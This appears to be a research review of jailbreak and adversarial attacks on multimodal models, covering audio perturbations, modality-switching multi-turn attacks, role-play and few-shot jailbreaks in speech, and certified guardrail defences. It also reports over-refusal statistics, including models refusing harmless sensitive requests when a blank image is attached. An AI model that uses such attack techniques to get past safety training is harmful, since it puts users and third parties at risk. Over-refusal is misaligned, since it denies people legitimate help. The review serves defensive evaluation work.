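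A recording can also contain sounds that have no written equivalent. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. They attacked these models by changing the soundtrack but not the pictures or the typed question. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so their results are about reliability rather than harmful answers. They assumed the attacker has full access to the model.

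Hussain and colleagues report that the most effective disturbance they tested on VideoLLaMA2 spoiled 96% of the correct answers on one set of questions, and one that targeted only the audio encoder spoiled 89%. Each disturbance was a single sound pattern added to every video, so the attacker didn't need a new one for each question. On questions about musical performances, the same two types spoiled only 14% and 13%, although an encoder disturbance tuned to those questions reached 89%. The disturbances remained effective in simulations of how sound changes in a room, but those made for one model had limited success on others.

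Text tests can't find this weakness, and the inequality doesn't protect against it. A disturbance that targets the encoder moves the representation of the sound away from its normal place, which increases the divergence until the limit exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for defences doesn't account for such attacks. In VideoLLaMA2, an intact picture and question usually didn't make up for a corrupted soundtrack on the first set of questions, roughly as the weakest-channel model predicts.

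### Certificates of robustness

Researchers can sometimes prove that small manipulations like these will fail. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to one particular input, within stated limits, will alter the label that a classifier assigns to it.

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first certified defence for models with several modalities. Their method has the classifier label many small random samples of an input, then chooses the label with the most votes. In one test, the classifier had to recognise emotions in video clips with 108 picture frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample contained five picture frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight frames of each kind, about 61% of the possible samples contain none of the changed frames, so the attacker can influence at most about 39% of the votes. In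 the worst case, all of those votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, so the attack cannot change the result if the leading label is ahead by more than about 78 percentage points.

With this limit of eight frames in each modality, the method guaranteed a correct label for more than 40% of the test clips, while an older method designed for single modalities guaranteed none. With ten frames in each, the new method also guaranteed none. These are small changes to a clip. The study's two tasks were labelling clips and finding the road in driving images, so neither involved a model that writes answers.

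In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied certificates more directly to AI safety by certifying LLaVA-Guard, a guardrail that labels a picture and its text as safe or unsafe. Their method runs the guardrail on 10,000 noisy copies of an input and calculates how much an attacker could reduce the share labelled unsafe by slightly altering the picture and adding a few tokens to the text.

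They also proved that separate certificates for text and images can't generally be combined into a certificate for both. Suppose one proof covers adding any three tokens while the image stays the same, and another covers any small change to the image while the text stays the same. An attacker who makes both changes stays within each limit, but neither proof covers the result. A joint certificate requires a proof that covers both changes at once.

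This matters most when the text and the picture are each safe alone but unsafe together. Delattre and colleagues collected 400 such examples and compared certificates on 100 of them. On average, the joint certificate was only slightly weaker than certificates for text or images alone. It covered 3.07 added tokens, against 3.26 for a text-only certificate, and allowing one added token reduced the average size of the image change it covered by about 6% compared with an image-only certificate. The method by Wang and colleagues certified none of the examples, because its random samples broke up the combination that made the input unsafe.

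The certified limits are still narrow. With moderate noise, the method certified 38% of examples against three added tokens and a small image change, but almost none against five or more added tokens. If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers only 0.33 tokens on average. The method also relies on a very cautious filter, which blocks an input if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies would be labelled unsafe. This makes unsafe inputs easier to certify but risks blocking harmless ones.

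Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. A more efficient implementation gave the same certificate in about 70% of the time, while a one-shot version took about 44 seconds but gave weaker guarantees. At these speeds, a tester could certify a few hundred chosen inputs but could hardly certify every request to a popular service.

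Such proofs are harder to extend to a generative model because its answer is a long text, picture or recording rather than one of a few labels. Many different answers may be safe, so the proof would have to show that the answer stays safe even if it changes. A certified guardrail offers indirect protection by screening the model's inputs. The certificate guarantees that the guardrail will still block a particular unsafe input after small changes to it, but doesn't cover unsafe inputs that the guardrail already misses.

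## Experiments that send the same request through different channels

To find out whether the channel matters, a tester can send a model the same request as typed words, speech and a picture, and compare how often it complies. If the attack, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same, any consistent difference must come from the channel. In these experiments, the channel has usually changed the average attack success rate less than the choice of attacker has. But a few models have large gaps between channels, and the more vulnerable channel differs from model to model.

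### Changing channels during a conversation

MUSE is an open-source platform that runs attacks on multimodal models and records every message, reply and judgment. Its developers published their first results in 2026 and revised them that August. The revised study covers about 11,700 runs, testing six models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families on 200 harmful goals. All six are at least a generation behind the leading models of late 2026.

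A judge model rated each reply on a five-level scale that separates full compliance, partial compliance and refusals. The "hard" success rate counts only full compliance, while the "soft" rate also counts partial compliance. For plain typed requests, the hard rate averaged 3.1% and the soft rate 4.4%. Other channels were usually no easier to exploit with a single message. The models refused 90–99% of the time in most cases, except when GPT-4o received pictures.

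Multi-turn attacks, in which an attacking model holds a conversation with the target and adapts to its replies, worked far better. The MUSE developers wanted to know whether changing the channel between messages would make these attacks even more effective. For example, a customer might type a question to the bakery's assistant about the flour in the house cake, ask about the eggs aloud, and then send a picture of a written question about the sugar. An assistant that would notice the pattern in three typed questions might miss it when the channel keeps changing.

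They tested attacks with switching and attacks without it on the same goals, so that neither version had an easier set. They also corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 71% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Switching did not reliably increase success in any of the 24 comparisons. In six, the whole confidence interval was in the range where switching lowered success. With 95% intervals, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so switching probably made some attacks less effective.

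### Why switching first seemed to help

The first version of the MUSE study, with about 3,700 runs, had concluded that switching weakens a model's defences early in a conversation and so speeds up an attack, even if the final success rate stays the same. The evidence was that the model fully complied after fewer turns on average with switching in eight of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was for one attack on Claude Sonnet 4, where the average fell from 10.0 turns to 5.3.

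These averages included only the successful runs. The 10.0 came from a single success, in a condition where the attack worked 2% of the time. Leaving out failures can make a worse attack look faster. Suppose ten customers try to get the recipe without switching channels. Six succeed after two turns and four after eight, for an average of 4.4. With switching, the same six succeed after two turns and the other four never do. The average falls to 2.0, although the attack now works less often. A fairer test would compare only the goals the attack achieved both with and without switching, or count each failure as taking the maximum number of turns.

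This selection effect doesn't explain every result. One attack on Qwen2.5-Omni took 2.1 turns with switching and 3.0 without, and the switching version succeeded every time, so it had no failures to leave out. Switching may have helped there, or the difference may be due to chance, but this result is much weaker evidence than a general speed-up would be. The revised study concludes that switching doesn't consistently increase success.

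Promptfoo's *Inter-Turn Modality Jailbreak*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, still repeats the original interpretation. It lists switching modality between turns as a way to get past safety training, with success rates of up to 90–100%. In the first version of the study, that range described multi-turn attacks in general. A developer who relied on the catalogue might spend much of a testing budget on switching and too little on multi-turn attacks.

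The revised result also has weaknesses. The judge and human raters agreed only moderately on which replies were full compliance, with a κ of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first version reported that a human rater agreed with the judge on 93% of 100 runs, but the two figures may reflect similar levels of agreement. If a judge and a human each label 9% of replies as full compliance, they will agree on 84% by chance, so 93% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.57. Random mistakes by a judge make differences between conditions look smaller than they are, so MUSE could have missed a small benefit from switching.

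The more important limit is that MUSE only converted text into other forms, so a spoken message or a picture of writing contained the same words as the typed version. The experiment can't detect failures that depend on a photograph's content or a speaker's tone of voice. It also provides little evidence about failures that occur only when different kinds of input are combined.

### The effect of the attacker and the judge

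The largest effect in MUSE came from replacing the model that wrote the attack messages, which raised one method's average success rate from 25% to 69%. Every change of channel had a much smaller effect.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who tests each new model with the same attacker may therefore see success rates fall in every channel, even if a newer attacker would still succeed.

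If one team tests typed requests with a weak attacker and another tests speech with a strong one, the difference between attackers can look like a weakness in speech. The attacker also has to suit the target, because one that almost always fails or almost always succeeds leaves no room for a difference between channels to appear. The first version of MUSE had this problem with its most successful attacks, which is partly why it began counting turns.

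When the budget is limited, testing one channel with a strong attacker may reveal more faults than testing all four with a weak one, but it will miss any fault that exists only in the other three.

The choice of judge model can also change the measured success rate by more than switching between most channels does. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, ran three existing multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks had success rates of 53%, 46% and 42% under one judge model, and 73%, 64% and 60% under another. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which compares multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions, also found that success rates depend heavily on the judge, because judges differ in how much progress they count as success.

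### Speech compared with text

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, sent 246 harmful requests to 12 audio models, once as text and once as synthetic speech, and used the same judge for both. The average success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. This average hides very different results for individual models:

| Model | Text | Speech | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
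| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 |

For the six models not in the table, speech was also higher, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. So the typical gap was small, and LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the higher average in speech. Without them, the average would be about 2.5 points lower for speech than for text.

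Peng and colleagues attribute those two models' high rates to a lack of safety training for audio. They think SpeechGPT and Spirit LM did better in speech mainly because these models understood speech poorly. VITA-1.5, the successor to VITA-1.0, had a gap of only 2.0 points, which suggests that a large gap doesn't have to be permanent.

The models' internal representations partly fit this explanation. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests formed a single cluster when spoken but separated clearly when typed. In Qwen2-Audio, which uses a similar kind of encoder, they were separate even when spoken. A model that connects speech and text poorly may be less safe with spoken requests than with typed ones, like LLaMA-Omni, or safer, like InteractiveOmni in Chen and colleagues' tests.

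Peng and colleagues conclude that the most promising design converts sound into discrete tokens and trains the model on mixed sequences of sound and text. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, whose rates were 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech. However, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM also use discrete tokens and had two of the four largest gaps between text and speech, while Qwen2-Audio doesn't use them and had one of the smallest. The details of training may matter more than the type of encoding.

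A model can comply with plain requests at similar rates in text and speech but still be much easier to attack in speech. Gemini 2.0 complied with 4.1% of plain typed requests and 5.7% of spoken ones, but a role-play attack succeeded 12.2% of the time in text and 72.4% in speech. Another attack, which adds examples of harmful answers, never worked on Gemini 2.0 in text but worked on 66.3% of requests in speech. The 66.3% counts a request if any of three versions of the recording worked. Two of the versions each worked at most 2% of the time, so a tester who tried only one of those would have seen the attack almost always fail.

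Averaged over all 12 models, two of the four written attacks worked better in speech and two worked worse:

| What the written attack relies on | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| Nested fiction | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Role-play | 33.2% | 22.8% |

A developer therefore can't correct a text result by adding a fixed amount for speech. The correction would depend on both the model and the attack.

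Peng and colleagues also tested four attacks devised for audio, with average success rates from 45.4% to 96.2%, which they interpret as evidence that audio models are highly vulnerable to manipulated sound. But some of this success comes from repeated attempts. One attack made 600 altered recordings of each request and counted a success if any worked, which happened for 88.9% of requests. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need only a 0.37% chance of success to produce that result. The most successful attack used GPT-4o to rewrite the words of a request over up to 30 rounds before converting them to speech. Its 96.2% success rate may therefore reflect a strong attacker more than a weakness in how the models process audio. A fair comparison would give the same attacker 30 rounds in text.

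### Real voices, languages and background sound

Much of the research on speech uses synthetic voices, which might not represent real callers. In JALMBench, using human voices made little difference. When six people recorded all 246 requests, the average success rate was 21.5%, within a point of the rate for the default synthetic voice. Changing the speaker's gender, the accent or the speech generator moved the average by at most 2.4 points. Individual models varied more. For example, a British accent cut SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1%.

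Tone and speed can also affect whether a model refuses harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured refusals of spoken questions that sound harmful but aren't, keeping the words and background the same. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these questions in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. A test with one voice could miss such differences, and an effect found in one model may be reversed in another.

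The evidence on languages is mixed. In JALMBench, spoken requests succeeded less often in all nine other languages than in English, with averages between 6.5% and 18.9%. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *RedVox*. They collected real recordings in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German and tested eight models that support all five languages. In English, 5.1% of replies were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages.

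The most likely explanation is that the models didn't understand some of the requests. Peng and colleagues suggest that their models had too little training in other languages, and a model that doesn't understand a harmful request will rarely give a useful answer to it. Savoldi and colleagues counted such replies separately as "safe by accident", and these made up 9.9% of the replies from GPT-realtime-2, the safest model in their test. A better speech model might understand those requests, so these replies aren't evidence that safety training worked.

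RedVox also tested whether recordings that add no information affect a model's replies. It paired typed harmful or stereotyping requests with silence, background noise, a babble of voices, or no recording. Most of the open models gave a higher share of unsafe or controversial replies with an irrelevant recording than with text alone, by up to 20% for Voxtral. Qwen3-Omni was the main exception, with an increase for only one type of recording.

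In another condition, people spoke the harmful content aloud and typed a short follow-up question. This produced the highest rates overall, between 10% and 44% depending on the model. The comparison with text is less exact than in JALMBench, because this condition split the request between two channels and often changed its wording. RedVox has no condition in which the whole request is spoken, so the effect of speech can't be separated from the effect of combining inputs.

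### Adding an image to the same text

Images have equally varied effects. Adding one slightly lowered the average success rate in Ford and colleagues' scenarios. Choi and colleagues found a larger drop when they added images to an existing multi-turn attack. On 60 requests, the text-only attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on average across three models, compared with 57.2% when the conversation included a generated image of the harmful subject.

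Most of the drop came from Llama 3.2 Vision, which complied with 38 of the 60 requests without images and 19 with them. The other two models together complied with five fewer requests with images. Choi and colleagues attribute Llama's result to stronger defences against harmful pictures. An openly harmful image can reveal a purpose hidden in the text.

Choi and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that tries each turn with and without an image and keeps the reply closest to the attacker's goal. On a smaller set of 30 requests, this attack succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a text-only version, a difference of two requests per model. Having the option to use images therefore helped the attacker a little, even though adding them by default had made the earlier attack less successful. A tester who only compares attacks that always include an image with attacks that never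 do would miss this.

An image can matter even when it shows nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models identical text with and without a plain white picture. They ran both versions in the same session, because some models' refusal rates drift between sessions even at settings meant to remove randomness. The requests included harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as privacy or self-harm, and a matching set of harmful ones:

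| Model | Harmless but sensitive requests refused, without → with blank image | Harmful requests answered, without → with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

On the first three models, the blank image reduced harmful answers but caused many more unnecessary refusals. Refusals of everyday requests on neutral subjects hardly changed, except on Flash-Lite, where they rose from 1% to 14%. Someone who measured only harmful answers would conclude that these models are safer with images and miss the increase in unnecessary refusals for ordinary users.

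Zhang and colleagues note that this caution could be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests. That wouldn't explain why refusals varied with the blank image attached. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black picture than with a white one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, it was 16 points higher with a large blank picture than with a small one. Adding filler text about as long in tokens as the pictures didn't make that model refuse more often than the plain request did, which rules out input length as the cause.

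Other open models became less safe. With the blank image, Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose by 39 percentage points. Hosting doesn't explain the difference between models, since Qwen3-VL-8B was hosted the same way, with no outside filter, and became more cautious about sensitive questions. Zhang and colleagues found no label, such as open or commercial, that predicts how a model will react.

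The RedVox and blank-image results make interactions harder to measure, because the log-odds formula uses a blank picture and a silent recording as its baseline, and neither is neutral for every model. Suppose a tester sends Pixtral-12B the same requests with a relevant picture and finds a success rate of 81%. That is the same as the rate with a blank picture, but 33 points higher than the rate with text alone. The comparison with the blank picture isolates the effect of the picture's content, while the comparison with text alone also includes the effect of attaching any picture. A tester who wants to know what happens when a user adds an image therefore needs the text-only rate as well as the blank-picture rate.

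## A benchmark that spreads one request across 24 input variations

Most of the experiments so far compared only two or three channels. *Omni-SafetyBench*, by Pan, Fu and colleagues, is a parallel benchmark, meaning it puts the same requests into every kind of input it covers. It presents 972 harmful requests in 24 variations each, for a total of 23,328 test items. The first version, from 2025, tested ten models, and the 2026 revision covers 11. On average, models became less safe as the number of modalities rose, but adding the second modality made a bigger difference than adding the third.

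The benchmark covers nine of the 15 possible combinations of text, audio, image and video. It includes each modality alone, text with each of the others, and text and audio with either an image or a video, so every mixed input contains text.

### How the benchmark presents a request

Suppose the request is "List the steps for making the house cake". In the four single-modality variations, the model receives the whole request as typed text, a picture of the words, a five-second video in which the words appear in sequence, or synthetic speech.

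The eight variations with two modalities move the key phrase, "house cake", out of the text and into a picture, a video or a recording. The typed part becomes something like "The image shows a product. List the steps for making it." A picture or video can show a generated cake, the written phrase, or both. A recording contains the spoken phrase, with or without three seconds of white noise.

The remaining 12 variations have three modalities. They give the key phrase twice, once in a picture or video and once in speech, and the typed part mentions both. Either copy is enough to complete the request, so these variations can't reveal a failure that requires information from both the visual input and the speech.

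The requests in the first version came from an older benchmark, *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which was built from 1,680 questions in 13 categories. Eight of those categories, such as fraud and malware, are plainly harmful and contain exactly 972 questions. Pan and colleagues therefore seem to have left out the questions about politics, law, finance, health and government decisions. That was probably wise, since one older model answered 79–95% of those questions even as plain text.

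All the requests are harmful, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't detect unnecessary refusals like those in the blank-picture experiment.

### How it scores the answers

Pan and colleagues first use question-and-answer pairs to check whether the model understood each input, then score safety only on the inputs it understood. This excludes answers that are safe only because the model didn't understand the input. The conditional attack success rate, A, is the share of understood inputs that led to harmful content, and the conditional refusal rate, R, is the share that the model refused.

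*Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) shows why such a check is needed. It presented facts to Qwen2.5-Omni as text and as speech, and traced the layer at which the answer to a question about them appeared. There was no gap between the two channels when the speech was intelligible, but garbled synthetic speech produced one that was unrelated to how the model handles audio in general.

But the check also makes comparisons between variations less exact, because the model may understand a different set of requests in each. Suppose the bakery's assistant understands all 100 typed requests for the recipe and gives it away ten times. When the same requests come as a picture with speech, it understands only 50 but still gives the recipe away ten times. The conditional rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although customers got the recipe equally often. The ordinary rate describes the risk today, while the conditional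 rate is the better guide to what might happen once the model understands more requests.

The two conditional rates make up a Safety-score:

S = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5.

For example, an attack success rate of 73.26% and a refusal rate of 16.52% give a score of 0.2674 × 1.0826 / 1.5, or 0.19. A model that always gives harmful content scores 0, and one that always refuses scores 1. A model that never gives harmful content and never refuses, perhaps because it talks about the dangers instead, scores 0.67. A lower score can therefore mean more harmful answers, fewer refusals, or both.

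Pan and colleagues also calculate a consistency score, e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's 24 Safety-scores. It equals 1 if all 24 are the same, and about 0.61 if σ is 0.1. The consistency score measures how little the Safety-scores vary, not how high they are. Unified-IO 2, an open model, had the second-highest consistency of the first ten models, at 0.81, because it was unsafe in almost every variation, with an average Safety-score of 0.28.

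### Results for one, two and three modalities

These are the average Safety-scores from the first version, along with the variation that Pan and colleagues list as each model's weakest:

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Weakest variation | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | Speech and text | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | Speech and text | 0.72 |
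| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Image, speech and text | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.57 | Image, speech and text | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | Image, speech and text | 0.60 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.56 | Image and text | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | Image, speech and text | 0.46 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.46 | Video, speech and text | 0.41 |
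| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.32 | Image and text | 0.14 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26 | Image, speech and text | 0.24 |

Across these 10 models, the score fell by an average of about 0.14 from one modality to two, and by another 0.05 from two to three. Across the 11 models in the revised version, the average falls were about 0.16 and 0.06. Some of the revised scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are about 0.1 higher than the formula gives from the published rates, but this discrepancy could change an average by only about 0.02.

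Averaged over the first ten models, the attack success rate rose from 16.8% with one modality to 28.1% with two, while the refusal rate fell from 63.8% to 45.4%. With three modalities, attack success rose again, to 34.4%, but refusals also rose, to 49.4%. Fewer answers were therefore neither harmful nor refusals with three modalities than with two.

The score can also exaggerate a change in harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 0.08 from one modality to two, but its attack success rate rose only from 5.3% to 7.8%. Most of the fall came from its refusal rate, which dropped from 69% to 49%. If the refusal rate had stayed the same, the score would have fallen by only 0.02.

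The attack success rate rose less with the third modality than with the second, even though the number of mixed combinations grows faster with each modality. These results therefore don't suggest that each modality multiplies the failures. If the third modality had raised the rate by the same factor as the second, the rate would have reached 46.8% instead of 34.4%. The third modality's increase was also smaller in log-odds, at 0.29 compared with 0.66, so the slowdown isn't just a result of percentages having an upper limit. Two steps are too few to predict what a fourth modality would do, and none of the 24 variations contains text, an image, audio and a video together.

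### What a second copy of the phrase adds

The averages for two and three modalities also differ in their mix of inputs. Only two of the eight two-modality variations contain speech, while all 12 of the three-modality ones do. A cleaner comparison keeps the same renderings throughout. For two models, the published results give the attack success rate with the phrase in speech, in a picture of the words, and in both:

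| Model | Speech | Picture | Both | Predicted by the weakest channel | Predicted by independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 49.8% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.0% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 64.7% |

With both copies, MiniCPM-o failed almost exactly as often as it did with the picture alone, which matches the weakest-channel prediction. VITA-1.5 failed somewhat less often than predicted. Part of that difference may be chance, because the prediction was based on the picture with text, its weakest variation, and an extreme result tends to overstate the true failure rate. Neither model failed as often as independent channels would imply. So when both channels repeat the same phrase, testing each separately would have given a good idea of the risk in these two models.

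Adding a picture of the phrase to speech raised the attack success rate by about 11 points on average across the ten models, but the effect varied widely. The rate rose by 37 points for VITA-1.5 and 34 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, but fell by 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing VITA-1.5 only with speech and text would have missed a serious weakness, but testing it with just a picture and text would have found it, without combining all three modalities.

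White noise had a smaller average effect. In tests without a picture, adding it to the spoken phrase raised the average attack success rate from 26.4% to 27.7%. Pan and colleagues conclude that noise further weakens the models' defences, but adding noise lowered the rate for both Gemini 2.5 Flash models by more than six percentage points.

### The weakest variation

The lower average scores are evidence that three-modality inputs are harder for these models. The number of models that did worst on such an input is weaker evidence. It was seven of 11 in the revised results, and Pan and colleagues interpret a similar count in the first version, six of ten, as a sign that models handle these inputs poorly. Half of the 24 variations have three modalities, so if each model's weakest variation were random, an average of 5.5 out of 11 would have three modalities, and there would be seven or more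 about 27% of the time.

The weakest variation differs between models, which matters more to a tester. The ten models in the first version had eight different weakest variations. The two Gemini 2.5 Pro models did worst with noisy speech and text, MiniCPM-o with an image and text, and Baichuan-Omni with a video, noisy speech and text. A developer therefore can't find a new model's worst case by testing only the variation that was worst for an older one.

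An average can hide such a weakness almost completely. VITA-1.5 averaged 0.61 overall, but it scored 0.33 on its weakest variation and had the best single-modality score of all ten models, 0.90. If a model scored 0.80 on 23 variations and 0.50 on the last, its average would still be 0.79. Its consistency score would fall to 0.74, which would show that the results vary but not which variation is weak.

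The overall average also gives half its weight to inputs with three modalities, only because 12 of the 24 variations Pan and colleagues created are of that kind. Evaluating a product whose customers mostly type would require different weights.

When several variations have similar scores, which one comes out weakest depends partly on chance. Seven of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's three-modality variations scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Even if the model understood all 972 requests in a variation, an attack success rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so another sample of requests could easily change the order. A tester could retest the lowest few variations on new requests before deciding which is worst. MiniCPM-o's score of 0.14 is too far below its average of 0.42 to be explained by chance.

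### Whether safety training carries over

Pan and colleagues also tested whether safety training on some modalities helps with others. They chose MiniCPM-o 2.6 because it was especially unsafe, and trained separate copies on two text datasets and two datasets of images with text. They measured how much of the gap between the original Safety-score and a perfect score the training closed:

| Training data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
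|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless (text) | 48% | 25% | 37% | 26% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 28% | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 48% | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 48% | 61% | 52% | 54% |

Each dataset closed the largest share of the gap on the kind of input it contained. Pan and colleagues argue that this makes any-to-any models hard to train for safety, because a dataset can cover only a few of the many possible combinations.

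The safety training also transferred a good deal. Neither image dataset contained any audio, but both closed just over half of the gap on inputs with an image, speech and text. The attack success rate on those inputs fell from 61% to 25% with VLGuard and 20% with SPA-VL, but a model that gives harmful answers to a fifth of such requests is still far from safe.

For the text datasets, the pattern depends on the measure. MiniCPM-o already scored 0.75 on typed requests, which left little room to improve. HH-Harmless raised that score by 0.12 and the other three by 0.18 to 0.22, so in absolute terms, training on text helped more with mixed inputs than with typed requests. For the image datasets, the gain was largest on images with text by either measure.

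Pan and colleagues then converted one text dataset and one image dataset into each of the four kinds of input in the table, and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the eight resulting datasets. Training on the matching kind of input worked only slightly better than training on the original data. The gains were smallest for inputs with an image, speech and text, even when the training data matched. So adding more kinds of input to the training data isn't enough to make this model safe, and much of what it learned from the original data carried over to the other kinds.

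Three methods that intervene while the model answers, without retraining it, did less well. They closed between 11% and 33% of the gap on inputs with all three modalities. When a detector finds a harmful answer, the best of these methods turns the image into a written description and asks the model for a safer answer.

Training only slightly reduced general ability. MiniCPM-o's accuracy on a separate test of questions about mixed inputs fell from 44.8% to between 42.6% and 44.0%, depending on the dataset. That test doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, though, so the copies with the best Safety-scores may have become less useful for harmless but sensitive questions. These results all come from one small model, and a model that starts out safer might respond differently to the training.

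### Why refusal rates are higher in MUSE

The results seem to conflict with the high refusal rates that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, found in almost every channel. Four of their models are also in the revised version of *Omni-SafetyBench*, and published refusal rates allow a direct comparison for two of them:

| Test | Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Text | 92% | 99% |
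| MUSE | Picture of the words | 94% | 96% |
| MUSE | Speech | 93% | 99% |
| MUSE | Video with picture and sound | 91% | 92% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | One modality | 75% | 72% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Two modalities | 45% | 54% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Three modalities | 46% | 62% |

Some of the difference in refusal rates comes from scoring. MUSE counts an answer as a refusal if it avoids helping without openly declining, for example by discussing why something is dangerous. The judge in *Omni-SafetyBench* looks for an answer that indicates a refusal, and in one of the paper's examples it records no refusal when a model shifts to warnings. The two studies also use different requests and judges. These differences can explain why refusal rates are lower in *Omni-SafetyBench* even for one modality.

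They don't readily explain why the rates then drop by another 17 to 31 points with two modalities. The more likely reason is that the request itself changes. In MUSE, the model always receives the complete request in its original words. When *Omni-SafetyBench* adds a second modality, it also splits the request, removes the key phrase from the typed part and rewords what remains. An assistant that recognises "house cake" in a typed question may react differently to "this product".

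MUSE's videos help to separate these explanations because they repeat the whole request in both picture and sound. The four models that accept video refused an average of 92% of these videos, compared with 95% of text requests. The two extra channels therefore made little difference when the wording stayed complete, which suggests that splitting and rewording cause much of the drop in *Omni-SafetyBench*. This isn't proof, because the requests were different.

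Other experiments also suggest that wording affects whether models respond safely. In a pilot by Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% when the image did. They then kept the image and the underlying intent fixed and changed the text from openly harmful to harmless wording. In the two models they examined, the harmful wording produced a much stronger internal tendency to refuse, although the models represented the two versions as similar in meaning. D'Incà and colleagues found that replacing an unsafe written prompt with a neutral one lowered refusal rates in every model they tested on a set of harmful images.

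Xiao and colleagues also examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a safety concern. A comprehension check can remove some of the first group, but the second group would remain, and those answers are real safety failures.

Wording is only part of the explanation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sent LLaVA-1.5-7B the same reworded questions with two kinds of image. The attack success rate was 45.4% with a generated picture of the subject and 71.5% with a picture of the written phrase, compared with 41.0% for the original question as text. If only the rewording mattered, both kinds of image should have produced similar rates. But the generated pictures may not always have conveyed the phrase, and *MM-SafetyBench* had no comprehension check to rule this out.

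### A design that would separate the causes

The most useful missing test is a split request that stays entirely in text, such as "The product is the house cake. List the steps for making it." *Omni-SafetyBench* has no such variation, so its results can't distinguish the effect of splitting a request from the effect of moving part of it into another channel. Four comparisons would separate the main causes:

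| Possible cause | First version of the request | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and rewording | The original request, typed | The key phrase and the reworded question, both typed |
| A different channel | The key phrase and the reworded question, both typed | The same question, with the phrase in a picture or in speech |
| Repetition | The key phrase typed once | The key phrase typed twice |
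| A third modality | The phrase in either a picture or speech | The phrase in both |

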